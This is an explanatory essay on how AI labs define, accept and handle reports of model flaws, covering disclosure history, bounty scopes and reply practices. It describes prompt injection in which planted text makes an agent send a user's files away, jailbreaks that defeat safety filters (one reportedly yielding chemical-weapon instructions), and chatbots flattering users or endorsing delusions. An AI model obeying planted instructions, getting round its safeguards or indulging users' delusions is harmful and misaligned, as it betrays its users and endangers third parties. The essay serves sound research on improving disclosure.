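# What AI labs ask people to report about their models, and what reporters may publish

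## What is a model issue, and what rules does software security already have for reporting one?

A model issue is any fault in an AI model or its safeguards that someone might report to the company that built it. These faults can be very different from each other. Suppose a person finds three in one company's chatbot: she can read another user's conversations, she can phrase requests so that the chatbot helps with things it should refuse, and she has noticed that it tends to agree with people who describe delusions. She wants to tell the company about all three and eventually write about them in public.

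Her route into another user's conversations is a security vulnerability, which is a weakness that lets an attacker reach data, accounts or functions they should not be able to. Software companies have dealt with such faults for decades, and it makes little difference that this product is a chatbot. CERT/CC, a team at Carnegie Mellon University that helps researchers and companies handle reports, defines a vulnerability more widely in *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, as any condition or behaviour that allows someone to violate a security policy, even an unwritten one.

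The method of attack may still be specific to AI. Some chatbots, called agents, can open files and send messages on a user's behalf. In a prompt injection, a third party plants text that makes an agent act against its user. For example, a stranger might hide an instruction in a document, and an agent that reads the document might obey it and send the user's files away. A finding can be both a prompt injection and a security vulnerability, because the first term describes the method and the second describes the result. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Woods and Li, 2025), a study of the reporting policies of 264 companies that sell AI products, describes a school of thought on which the method hardly matters. On this view, a command that leaks sensitive data is a vulnerability whether it exploits a database or a language model.

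The phrasing that defeats the chatbot's refusals is a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. The attacker is the user and doesn't break into anyone's account. Any harm falls on the people the user targets with the model's help. People worry more about universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of harmful requests, than about jailbreaks that work for a single request. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, cite research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of the four leading models it covered. Both have reported jailbreaks to labs (the companies that build the models) and have complaints about how it went, which may color their descriptions of the labs' conduct.

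A behavioural flaw is a harmful or unreliable pattern in what a model says or does without any attack. Examples include agreeing with delusions, flattery and deception. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, by Longpre and Appel, lists bad mental health advice among the harms that AI systems already cause. In such a case, the company has no attacker to shut out, and the user who gets the advice may be the person least likely to notice that it is bad.

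### From private report to publication

Software security already has an established procedure for her first finding, the leak of conversations, called coordinated disclosure. The finder reports the fault privately first and publishes it at a time agreed with the developer.

The person who found the fault writes to the company and describes it in enough detail for an engineer to reproduce it. Someone there confirms that the fault is real and ranks it against the other reports in the queue. Engineers then build and test a remedy, ideally a patch, which is a change to the code that removes the fault. She keeps the finding to herself while they work, for a limited period called the embargo. When it ends, she or the company or both publish an account of the fault and the remedy, and whoever runs the software installs the fix. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can often install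 a fix quickly, but the maker of an internet-connected appliance may have to replace the hardware.

The embargo exists because a public warning without a remedy can help attackers more than users. But CERT/CC's guide warns that a leak becomes more likely the longer an embargo lasts and the more people know the secret, and that if one person can find a vulnerability, someone else can too. Evidence that attackers are already exploiting the vulnerability is usually a reason to publish sooner.

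A vulnerability disclosure policy is an organisation's published rules for reporting faults to it, with or without payment. Its scope is the list of issues that the organisation accepts. A bug bounty is a programme that pays for accepted reports, often according to a severity rubric, which is a written scale of how serious an issue is. Of the 264 companies that Piao and colleagues examined, 40% ran a bug bounty, 16% had a disclosure policy without payment, 8% offered little more than a contact address, and 36% had no public channel for reports. The sample includes many small software firms, though, and only 8% of the companies that provide models had no public channel.

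Our finder also has a legal worry, since a company's terms of service may forbid the probing that revealed the fault. Longpre and Appel point to bans on "reverse engineering" and automatic data collection, which a company could read broadly enough to cover honest research. A company can address this worry with a safe harbour, which is a promise not to sue or ban people who do research in good faith under stated rules.

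An NDA, or non-disclosure agreement, is a contract that forbids the signer from revealing specified information. It can keep a finder quiet indefinitely, while an embargo eventually ends. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that labs' paid jailbreak programmes rely on NDAs with no end date, whereas the older custom in software was to stay silent for a few months.

### How researchers and vendors came to agree on deadlines

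That custom came out of a long dispute. In 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, infected many defence and research computers. The Computer Emergency Response Team, later CERT/CC, dates from 14 November of that year, according to the computing magazine Communications of the ACM. A month later DARPA (1988), the US defence research agency that funded the team, announced it as a focal point for finding and repairing vulnerabilities.

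According to Schneier (2001), writing in his security newsletter *Crypto-Gram*, CERT then became a clearinghouse, an independent body that receives reports, passes them to every affected developer and coordinates publication. CERT checked each report and published only once a fix existed, so vendors (the companies whose products had the faults) had no reason to hurry. Some vendors threatened researchers who wanted to go public, and many faults went unfixed for years. Frustrated researchers began to post complete details on public mailing lists, a practice known as full disclosure, and vendors that had ignored private letters rushed to issue patches.

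Attackers can also use what is published on these mailing lists. In 2001 Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, called the practice "information anarchy" and blamed it for several destructive worms, including Code Red. Schneier granted that publication helps attackers but thought it did more good than harm, partly because attackers often know about a fault before the vendor does, and partly because vendors had a record of neglecting faults that weren't made public. He was a partisan in this debate, but CERT/CC had by then moved some way towards his position. Hernan (2000), in *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, announced that from 9 October 2000 CERT/CC would publish vulnerabilities 45 days after the first report, whether or not the vendor had a patch.

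The rule allowed for exceptions, such as faults under active attack or ones that only a change to a technical standard could fix. According to CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, large organisations already find 45 days tough, so a shorter limit would not help much. Staying silent until a fix exists would not keep the fault secret either, since finders who see no responsible way to publish tend to do so on their own to pressure the vendor to act.

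Microsoft came to accept cooperation in *Announcing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010), which dropped the older phrase "responsible disclosure". That phrase had implied that anyone who did otherwise was irresponsible. Under Microsoft's definition, the finder withholds the details until the vendor has had a chance to offer a tested remedy, unless attacks are already under way. The definition sets no deadline, and the two sides never fully agreed on this point. CERT/CC's deadline applies whether or not the vendor is ready, while Microsoft's definition gives the vendor considerable influence over when the details come out. In *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'*, Schneier argued that private reporting works only when backed by the threat of publication. The history he recounts supports him, at least for vendors reluctant to spend money on fixes.

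AI has reopened the question of how long a vendor should have to fix a bug before it is made public. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for vulnerabilities in Google's and other companies' products, used to allow 90 days for a fix and 30 more for users to install it. It dropped the extra 30 days in November 2026, as Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026) reports. The limit falls to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. The team argues that language models help attackers find the same bugs sooner and turn a published patch into a working attack faster, so keeping a bug secret delays attacks for less time than it used to.

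Anthropic, the lab behind the Claude models, announced similar limits the same month for bugs it finds in other people's software. For reports made from January 2027, the limit is 30 days for serious bugs and 45 for the rest. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* notes that these limits do not generally apply to bugs that outsiders report to Anthropic. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) sets no deadline by default, because complex bugs may take longer to resolve.

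ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* quotes the researcher Marcus Hutchins, who expects the shorter limits to make the people who maintain software burn out and give up. The old quarrel over disclosure also continues. In May 2026 Microsoft condemned the publication of six vulnerabilities in its products before it had patches ready. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Condemns "Uncoordinated" Zero Day Disclosures* reports that someone who claimed to be the publisher replied that Microsoft had deleted their reporting account and never paid them. The magazine could not verify the claims.

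CERT/CC has continued operating throughout. Its online case-handling platform, VINCE, is the main disclosure tool of CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, as Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* explains. Since July 2026, VINCE has also received reports of AI flaws through a new public form, described in Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*.

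### Where a chatbot stops resembling a program

Many people want to use software security's existing reporting procedures for AI. Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025) find in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* that the reporting of AI flaws lags far behind software security, and they propose borrowing from bug bounties to close the gap. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) agree in *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* that software has the better system, but think that flaws in models differ enough to need a specialised one. The existing procedure works as it stands for the leaked conversations, but applying it to the other two findings raises problems.

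A model fault may have no discrete patch. A programmer can often find the faulty line of code in ordinary software, but a model's behaviour is learned from data. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observes that this makes a model's weaknesses harder to identify precisely, though they can be easy to exploit. CERT/CC's *Common Challenges in Vulnerability Analysis and Response* says it is not always clear what "fixing" an AI vulnerability would mean. If the company retrains its chatbot and it then agrees with delusions half as often, it is hard to say whether that counts as a fix, so an embargo that lasts "until the fix" has no obvious end.

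According to Piao and colleagues, OpenAI has used this point to argue that model issues fit badly into bug bounties. Barton-Cooper and Gleave answer that defenders can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. The two claims conflict less than they seem to, because a lab may well be able to stop the reported jailbreak within days while the model remains open to others that nobody has thought of yet. An embargo could sensibly last until the lab stops the reported jailbreak, but hardly until it stops all the others.

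A model can also answer the same question well one day and terribly the next, so a single screenshot doesn't show whether a bad answer is typical or a fluke. Five of the companies in the survey by Piao and colleagues gave lack of reproducibility as a reason to refuse AI reports. Longpre and Appel suggest that a report about a model's outputs should state how often the bad output appears across relevant prompts. Our finder would then write that the chatbot endorsed a delusion in, say, 12 of 200 test conversations, and someone would still have to decide whether that rate is too high.

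The same fault may also affect several companies' models. In ordinary software this happens when products share a component, but with AI one prompt can defeat products that rival companies trained separately. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) lists one jailbreak that works against eight services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. CERT/CC notified most of the companies on 6 March 2025 and published 50 days later, close to its usual limit. According to the notice, companies had changed their services to block the jailbreaks, but its entries for six of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, contain no statement from the company. If the finder had told only one company and published after that company's fix, the other services could still have been vulnerable.

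The Chinese lab DeepSeek did reply to CERT/CC, calling the finding a traditional jailbreak rather than an architectural vulnerability. The notice lists DeepSeek as "not affected". The two sides could disagree about whether the finding was a vulnerability without disputing what the model had done.

Disagreement of this sort is common with model issues, though rare when a stranger can read your messages, because whether a model's behavior is a fault at all may be a matter of opinion. Seven companies in the survey by Piao and colleagues ruled out certain AI reports on the ground that the model was behaving as expected. The delusions are even harder to classify, since people reading the same transcript can disagree about whether the chatbot is feeding an illness or being gentle with a frightened person. An embargo is also harder to justify here than for a jailbreak, because there may be no attacker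 to withhold the information from, and an early warning might help users or their families.

CERT/CC reduces coordinated disclosure to two questions that everyone involved keeps asking: what should I do with this knowledge, and who else needs to know what, and when? For the person with the chatbot, the questions are which of her findings she should report and to whom, and what she may publish about each one and when.

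## Which issues do labs ask people to report, and why are jailbreaks often left out?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all pay for reports of problems like the leaked conversations our finder discovered. They mostly don't pay for jailbreaks, although OpenAI and Anthropic make an exception for universal jailbreaks that draw out information about biological threats. None of the three advertises a reward for reporting that a chatbot agrees with delusions, and such reports go to a feedback form or an email address.

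When a lab calls an issue "out of scope", it often means only that the bounty will not pay for it. The lab may still want the report and accept it elsewhere. Reporters can easily miss this because labs spread their instructions over several pages, which were written at different times and are not always consistent.

### OpenAI's three bounties

OpenAI's Security Bug Bounty takes conventional vulnerabilities, such as ways to reach data or features that an account isn't authorised to use. The leaked conversations fall under this programme. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns* reports that the programme rewarded 409 vulnerabilities between April 2023 and March 2026. OpenAI raised the rewards steeply in November 2026. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, a critical vulnerability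 in a core product like ChatGPT now earns up to $30,000 before bonuses, and an exceptional one can earn $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses.

On 25 March 2026 OpenAI added a Safety Bug Bounty for problems that could do real harm without being security vulnerabilities. OpenAI (2026) sorts them into three categories. The first covers agents, such as when a third party's text hijacks a user's agent or an agent takes forbidden actions at scale on OpenAI's website. Researchers can also report other harmful actions by agents if they show that the harm is plausible and material. The second covers leaks of OpenAI's secrets, including outputs that reveal proprietary information about how its models reason. The third covers ways to cheat account controls, such as evading a ban or a check for automated use. The journalist Quinn puts the top reward at $7,500, far below what the security programme pays.

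Much of this list protects OpenAI as much as its users. Hijacked agents probably matter most to ordinary people, and OpenAI requires that the attack work at least 50% of the time. This rule gives reporters something definite to measure and keeps engineers from chasing flukes. But the success rate is a poor guide to the harm. If an attacker sends a malicious document to 10,000 people and succeeds with one in five, 2,000 agents have been hijacked, yet the attack falls below the threshold. OpenAI's announcement also doesn't specify how many times a reporter should try the attack, or whether a slightly reworded attack counts as the same one.

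OpenAI's wording on jailbreaks is harder to follow. The announcement first puts jailbreaks out of scope without qualification. It later rules out "general content-policy bypasses without demonstrable safety or abuse impact", such as jailbreaks that yield rude language or facts anyone could find with a search engine. A reader could infer that a jailbreak with demonstrable impact is in scope. OpenAI may also reward flaws outside its categories, case by case, if they open a direct path to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". Most likely, jailbreaks are out of scope by default and a few might qualify under this exception, but someone with a serious one couldn't be sure until OpenAI replied.

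The exception is also demanding. A chatbot that endorses delusions arguably offers a direct path to user harm, but our finder would still have to identify a discrete step that would stop it, and it's hard to see what she could write beyond "train it to be less agreeable".

In biology, OpenAI does pay for jailbreaks, through a private programme. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which opened for applications on 23 April, offered $25,000 to the first person to find one prompt that got the model to answer all five biological safety questions in a fresh chat without triggering moderation. On 9 July OpenAI (2026) made the programme ongoing and doubled the reward to $50,000. Testing on GPT-5.5 ended on 27 July, which left GPT-5.6 as the model in scope. OpenAI tells accepted researchers about later changes, so outsiders may not know which models are currently in scope. Applicants state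 their affiliation and experience, and those accepted must sign an NDA.

As of November 2025, OpenAI's older bounty page directed people to report jailbreaks, hallucinations and other complaints about what a model says through a feedback form for model behaviour, and promised no money for them. In "very limited cases" OpenAI might reward academic research on model safety, which researchers could submit as a paper. OpenAI put a warning in capitals both above and below these instructions, telling readers to stop and not to skim, presumably because many people had been sending jailbreaks to the bounty program.

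### Anthropic's bounties, forms and inboxes

Anthropic runs its public bounty on HackerOne, which hosts such programmes for many companies. The bounty's policy of 7 May 2026 covers only vulnerabilities in Anthropic's infrastructure and code, and excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations. Anthropic still asks anyone who finds a jailbreak or another safety issue to email modelbugbounty@anthropic.com with enough detail to reproduce it. Our finder could send both her jailbreak and the delusions there, without expecting payment.

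Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) gives a different address for the same reports, usersafety@anthropic.com. The two pages still listed different addresses in June 2026. Both inboxes may reach the same team, but a finder can't tell. The bounty policy is more recent, which is a reason to prefer its address, and there is no harm in copying in the other.

Anthropic's bounty policy doesn't mention prompt injection by name, so the company could treat a successful injection as a security vulnerability and pay for it, or as an issue with "model content and responses" and pay nothing. The closest guidance is about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Anthropic still welcomes reports of ways to make Claude Code run commands without the user's permission, but warns that it will probably close them as duplicates while it works on a broader fix.

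Like OpenAI, Anthropic pays for universal jailbreaks in biology. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), dated 16 March, offers up to $35,000 for each new one that defeats its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that screen the model's inputs and outputs. People apply, sign an NDA, and receive a set of harmful biological questions and free access to a model protected by the current filters. Payment depends on how detailed and accurate the model's answers are, so a jailbreak that works on only one question, or gets only vague answers, is unlikely to earn a reward.

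Anthropic also has a form, *Public Vulnerability Reporting* (2026), which requires no application and lets anyone submit a universal jailbreak that elicits information about biological threats. It mentions no reward, so someone who didn't know about the private programme could submit without payment a finding that might have earned a participant $35,000. The form covers only biology, so a universal jailbreak that worked for chemical weapons but not for biology would have to go to one of the email addresses.

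The newest reporting channel covers cyber jailbreaks, which get a model to help with cyberattacks. Anthropic opened this programme on HackerOne at the start of July 2026, when it re-released Claude Fable 5, a model with strong hacking skills, behind stricter filters. El lado del mal's *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026), a post on a Spanish security blog, says a jailbreak led to the government ban that had taken Fable off the market. It also says OpenAI's bounty for ChatGPT still excludes jailbreaks.

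A cyber jailbreak gets past filters that should have stopped it, and Anthropic is unusually specific about what the filters should stop. Fable should refuse to help with harmful tasks such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a water supply. For now it should also refuse riskier professional work such as penetration testing, where a company hires people to break into its own systems, because Anthropic can't yet tell the professionals from the criminals. It should help with debugging and installing patches. A middle group of milder tasks includes searching for vulnerabilities that other tools can already find. Anthropic blocks a large share of these requests as a precaution but expects many to get through, so getting one past the filters is a minor finding.

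Whether an issue counts also depends on what other companies' models can do. Anthropic wants to stop Fable from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot find, and fewer vulnerabilities will qualify as those models improve. Anthropic used similar reasoning to play down the jailbreak report that it reviewed with the government before the re-release. In its tests, many less capable models, including some from competitors, could identify the same vulnerabilities that Fable had. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the comparison is sensible, and a finder could run it before reporting.

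Techniques that reveal Fable's system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) are out of scope because Anthropic publishes its system prompts. Anthropic doesn't mention a reward in its announcement of the channel, although El lado del mal calls the programme a bug bounty. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic was also working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a shared rubric for rating how severe jailbreaks are.

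### Google and the rest

Google started its AI Vulnerability Reward Program in October 2025, replacing rules for AI products that it had added to an older programme in 2023. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists the issues it covers, nearly all of which are things an attacker does to somebody else, such as altering a victim's account, leaking a victim's data, or stealing the parameters of one of Google's models. The top reward of $20,000 is for attacks that change a victim's account or data in a flagship product such as Search or the Gemini app, and rewards are smaller for attacks on less prominent products.

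Google leaves out jailbreaks, prompt injections and "alignment issues", meaning cases where a model doesn't behave as its developers intended, though it does want people to report them through a function inside each product. Most likely Google judges a report by the attack's effect, so an injection that alters someone's account qualifies and one that only makes the chatbot say something silly does not. That would explain why it excludes prompt injections but offers a $20,000 reward for attacks on a victim's account, even though planted text is an obvious way to carry out such an attack. Google made the same distinction in its 2023 table, where it accepted injections that changed a victim's account without the victim noticing and rejected jailbreaks because they happen "in your own session".

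The latest version of *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) gives the best overview of other large companies. It surveys the policies of 264 AI companies and follows them until August 2025. It places Microsoft and Meta, along with Google and Anthropic, among nine companies that actively encourage reports about AI. Microsoft had revised its rules on AI more often than any other company in the survey, mostly to refine how it judges reports and what it pays for them. It also describes the kinds of attack it accepts instead of only listing them. Meta excludes problems that a finder cannot consistently reproduce.

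Huawei's disclosure policy doesn't mention AI. A researcher can report what they see as a fault in one of its models, but has no indication of whether Huawei considers it one. DeepSeek hinted at its own view when it told CERT/CC that a jailbreak was not an architectural vulnerability.

| Lab | Issue | Accepted? | Channel | Paid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security vulnerability | Yes | Security Bug Bounty | Yes, up to $100,000 before bonuses |
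| OpenAI | Prompt injection that hijacks an agent | Yes, if it works at least 50% of the time | Safety Bug Bounty | Yes, up to $7,500 |
| OpenAI | Universal jailbreak in biology | Yes, from accepted applicants | Private biology programme | Yes, $50,000 |
| OpenAI | Other jailbreaks and behavioural flaws | Not in the bounties, with rare exceptions | Feedback form | Normally no |
| Anthropic | Security vulnerability | Yes | Public bounty on HackerOne | Yes |
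| Anthropic | Universal jailbreak in biology | Yes, from accepted applicants | Private programme on HackerOne | Yes, up to $35,000 |
| Anthropic | Universal jailbreak in biology | Yes, from anyone | Public form | No reward mentioned |
| Anthropic | Cyber jailbreak of Fable 5 | Yes | Separate HackerOne programme | No reward mentioned |
| Anthropic | Other jailbreaks and behavioural flaws | Not in the bounty, but welcome | Email | No |
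| Google | Attack on a victim's account or data | Yes | AI Vulnerability Reward Program | Yes, up to $20,000 |
| Google | Jailbreaks and behavioural flaws | Not in the programme, but welcome | Reporting function in each product | No |
| Microsoft (2025) | Listed types of AI vulnerability | Yes | Bounty | Yes |
| Meta (2025) | AI vulnerabilities that recur consistently | Yes | Bounty | Yes |
| Huawei (2025) | Any AI issue | Policy is silent | General security channel | Unclear |

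### How typical are these labs?

Most companies that sell AI products give much less guidance to people who find flaws. Piao and colleagues drew their sample from the research firm Gartner's lists of AI products in nine categories, counting each company once. They searched for each company's policy on its website, on bounty platforms and through search engines. They found 168 policies, and 48 companies mentioned AI vulnerabilities in theirs. To check that their reading of the policies was reliable, two of the researchers independently labelled 100 passages, and they agreed closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

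They found 46 companies, or 17%, that spell out how they treat AI issues. (An earlier version of the paper gives 16%.) Another 115, or 44%, have some way to report faults but say nothing about AI. The paper labels the remaining 103, or 39%, "restrictive", which makes them sound more hostile than they are, since 96 have no public channel for reports and only seven refuse AI reports outright. Tripadvisor, one of the seven, declares attacks on its AI systems "ineligible". The bank Nubank describes its exclusion as temporary.

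A company may act on a report about AI even if its policy doesn't mention AI. For example, Cursor, which makes a programming tool, has fixed a prompt injection that let attackers run code. Platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd host 49 of the policies that don't mention AI, and their forms offer a menu of AI vulnerabilities, so the finder can select a type of issue that the company has never agreed to accept.

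Policies that name particular issues accept some far more often than others. All nine that mention unauthorised access to data accept it, as do ten of the 14 that mention prompt injection. Only three of the 11 that mention jailbreaks accept them, and only one of the seven that mention hallucinations does. Ten accept harmful or insecure output and 12 don't. These numbers are small, but like Google's rules, they suggest that companies accept a fault more readily when someone describes it as a security breach than when they describe only what the model said.

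Published rewards suggest that companies do consider AI faults important. Of 33 bounties with public rewards for AI vulnerabilities, 20 paid the same as for ordinary ones, nine paid more and four paid less. The survey ended before OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty and Anthropic's cyber channel opened, and the researchers had no access to private programmes, which account for most of the jailbreaks labs pay for. The survey therefore probably understates how many jailbreak reports the leading labs now accept, though it offers little evidence of what happens to those reports.

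The survey's findings on behavioural flaws are more worrying. Piao and colleagues compared the policies with a public database of incidents involving AI. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents that involved companies in the sample, yet only 5% of companies accept reports about such content. The database relies heavily on press coverage, and journalists are more likely to write about a chatbot's outrageous answer than about a quietly repaired leak, so the true share may be lower. Even so, the gap is large. The researchers recommend that companies at least give people a dedicated way to report these issues and track the trends, but don't ask companies to include them in their bounties.

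### Do jailbreaks belong in a bounty?

On its older bounty page, OpenAI said it excluded jailbreaks because safety issues are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". Bounties are designed for discrete bugs, where someone reports the bug, an engineer fixes it, and the company pays once. If a hundred people each send a different phrasing of the same trick, it's unclear whether the lab owes one reward or a hundred. Anthropic's public bounty has a rule for ordinary software that several vulnerabilities with one underlying cause earn a single payment, but applying it to jailbreaks would require someone to decide what the underlying cause was.

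Google's objection is that problems with content need long-term study of trends across many reports, whereas a reward programme exists to give individual researchers a quick answer and a payment. A report from inside the product can also include details such as which model was in use and what came earlier in the conversation. This seems right for the delusions. Google can learn little from one transcript, but several thousand could show which users are at risk and whether the last update made things worse.

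Piao and colleagues report two other reasons Google rejects jailbreaks: they affect only the user's own session, and preventing them completely may be infeasible. I don't think either reason holds up well for the worst cases.

A jailbreak that affects only the user's own session can still lead to harm for other people. If someone uses a chatbot to plan an attack with a pathogen, the victims may never have used the chatbot. A problem can also be worth reporting when a complete fix is infeasible. Google pays for reports of certain bugs that make phishing easier, although nobody expects phishing to end.

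Several companies in the survey consider many jailbreaks unimportant. Eight exclude AI issues that have no demonstrable impact, and four exclude issues because the risk is low. These exclusions are understandable. If a lab paid people for every report of getting a chatbot to swear, its staff would spend their days reading those reports, and serious ones would be delayed.

The main counterargument, from Barton-Cooper and Gleave, is that a few examples can be enough to block a whole class of jailbreaks. A lab can take a reported jailbreak, generate many variations on it, and train a filter to recognise them. If so, a single report can be very useful. The argument is weaker for jailbreaks unlike any the lab has seen, and a filter that is too broad will also block innocent requests.

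OpenAI's offer of $50,000 for a universal jailbreak in biology is better evidence that it finds such reports useful. Its biology programme avoids the difficulties by defining success in advance: a prompt must get answers to every question in a fixed set. Anthropic also uses a fixed set, and grades the answers. So neither company has to decide whether rude language is a bug, or pay for a trick that works once.

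A report can also be useful when no fix follows. Anthropic says its biology programme aims, among other things, to assess continuously how well its safeguards work and to test whether its monitoring notices attacks. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes an earlier challenge in which Anthropic had outsiders test its new classifiers on a demonstration version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The lab also learns something if skilled people try hard for weeks and fail.

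Piao and colleagues are more critical. They think statements like OpenAI's suggest that companies are selling products they admit they can never fix, or at least not directly. They repeat the security engineer Ross Anderson's summary of the software industry's old attitude, "ship it Tuesday and get it right by version three". They also allow that safeguards may improve with time and attention, and cite Anthropic's decision to expand its bounty as an example of this more hopeful view.

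The case for excluding behavioural flaws and jailbreaks that work on a single request is convincing, because one report of either is rarely conclusive. It is much less convincing for universal jailbreaks, because a single working example proves that the safeguard has failed across many requests, without any long-term study of trends. A lab that doesn't want to pay for jailbreak reports still needs a way to receive them.

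The British government's National Cyber Security Centre, which advises on computer security, and AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, suggest that developers run separate programmes for safeguard bypasses, using what has worked in vulnerability disclosure. Developers could then accept jailbreak reports without adding them to the security queue. A separate programme could have its own scope and definition of success, and people who understand models could read the reports. That would answer most of OpenAI's and Google's objections, which are largely about forcing jailbreaks into a system built for security vulnerabilities.

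The two biology programmes already resemble this proposal, except that participants must first apply and sign an NDA. Anthropic's cyber channel comes closer because it invites submissions from security researchers generally, but it covers only one model and one kind of harm. Someone who finds a universal jailbreak for fraud, for example, has only a feedback form at OpenAI and a choice of two email addresses at Anthropic.

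## What happens to a report once it is sent?

Labs promise to reply to people who report security vulnerabilities. They promise much less to people who report a model's output, and some of those people never get a reply.

### What a thumbs-down can carry

Most people bothered by a chatbot's answer will click the thumbs-down button under it, if they do anything, rather than look up an email address. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's version of the button for their August 2026 article. It let them label an answer as offensive or unsafe, or report that the model had taken a harmful action. Google didn't acknowledge the report and gave them no way to check whether anyone had acted on it. They also tried Google's form for legal complaints, where users explain why the content is unlawful in their country. Google warns on the form that sending it doesn't guarantee any action.

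Both options deal with particular answers. Someone who has found a universal jailbreak needs to describe a method and the range of requests it works on, and neither option has room for that. Barton-Cooper and Gleave could see only the sender's side, so their test doesn't show how many people at Google read these reports or what they do with them, but it does show that a sender can't find out.

At OpenAI, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down click may influence the model without anyone reading it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two uses for these clicks. One is in A/B tests, where OpenAI gives a new version of a model to a small number of users and checks whether they seem to like it. The other is in training, where a model writes answers, reward signals rate them, and OpenAI adjusts the model to make highly rated answers more likely. The clicks can be one of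 those signals.

This makes a click something like a vote, given without reasons. A thumbs-down might mean that the answer was false, dull or dangerous. Clicks can also be misleading about the flaw our finder noticed, because a user may well click thumbs-up when the chatbot has just endorsed their delusions.

OpenAI also looks for problems that nobody has reported. On its alignment blog, it describes using AI models to search old conversations, where users' settings allow it, for signs that the user's mood got worse. The models then check whether ChatGPT might have caused this by doing something wrong. This could catch harms that users never thought to report, but it would probably miss flattery that users enjoy.

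### When a specialist writes in

A specialist who reports a security vulnerability has a good chance of seeing it fixed. In *OpenAI tightens AI safety rules as Claude exposes flaws in its systems*, Rai describes how Hacktron AI, a security startup, used Anthropic's Claude to take part in OpenAI's bug bounty. Its researchers got into an employee's ChatGPT account and OpenAI's private code repository. To prove they had access, they submitted a proposed change to the code. They left sensitive information alone and reported their findings. OpenAI did an internal review and fixed the vulnerabilities.

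In its disclosure policy, Anthropic promises to acknowledge a submission within three business days, evaluate it promptly, make "best efforts" to keep the reporter updated, and work with them on publishing safely. It alone decides whether a vulnerability exists, and it promises to fix one only as far as is feasible.

These promises apply only to security vulnerabilities. Anthropic gives no reply time for jailbreaks and other safety issues emailed to it. If our finder reported the leaked conversations on a Monday, she could expect an acknowledgement by Thursday, but she would have no such date for the jailbreak or the delusions.

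An acknowledgement is a small thing to promise, since it confirms only that the report arrived. But it helps someone with a dangerous finding decide whether to wait, try another address or ask somebody else for help.

In October 2025, Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI, the lab now called SpaceXAI. He wrote to safety@x.ai, the address the company's bounty programme gives for model issues. He attached screenshots of several harmful answers, including redacted evidence that the model had given clear instructions for building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

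This is one person's account of one report, and xAI may have read the report and fixed the problem without telling him. But he sent a serious finding to the address the company asked people to use and still couldn't tell whether anyone had seen it.

Having contacts at a lab helps reporters get attention for their findings. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say they have needed to approach people they knew on the relevant teams, which most researchers can't do. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several labs before release. He finds that labs listen to FAR.AI but dispute how severe its findings are, decide for themselves when to update their safeguards, and don't guarantee that they will act on any particular finding.

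### Would a lab rather not know?

The simplest explanation for an unanswered report is that the lab has too few people to read reports or organises them badly. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that labs may also fear lawsuits. Someone who sues a company for negligence has to show that it failed to take reasonable care, which is easier if they can show that it knew about the danger. A lab that logs a jailbreak report and replies to it creates evidence that it knew, so it might prefer not to acknowledge the report.

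They offer two pieces of evidence. The first is a 2024 warning from legal scholars that a record of a model's risks "might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". The scholars were discussing developers who document the risks of their own models, which isn't quite the same as answering a stranger's email. The second is OpenAI's April 2026 testimony in support of SB 3444, a bill to limit liability for mass harm traceable to the most advanced AI. OpenAI backed away from the bill after a public backlash.

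The testimony is good evidence that OpenAI worries about liability, but it doesn't show that OpenAI or anyone else ignored a report for that reason. OpenAI also pays people to report universal jailbreaks in biology, which creates records that a lawyer worried about liability would want to avoid, although an NDA keeps the findings private. Ignoring a report is also poor protection, because the sender keeps a copy of the email, and a court might think worse of a company that ignored a warning than of one that replied and tried to fix the problem.

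The incentive could still exist, especially if a company's lawyers think mainly about what its own staff write down. But the case for it rests on inference, and poor organisation would explain xAI's automated reply just as well.

### How GPT-4o's flattery got through

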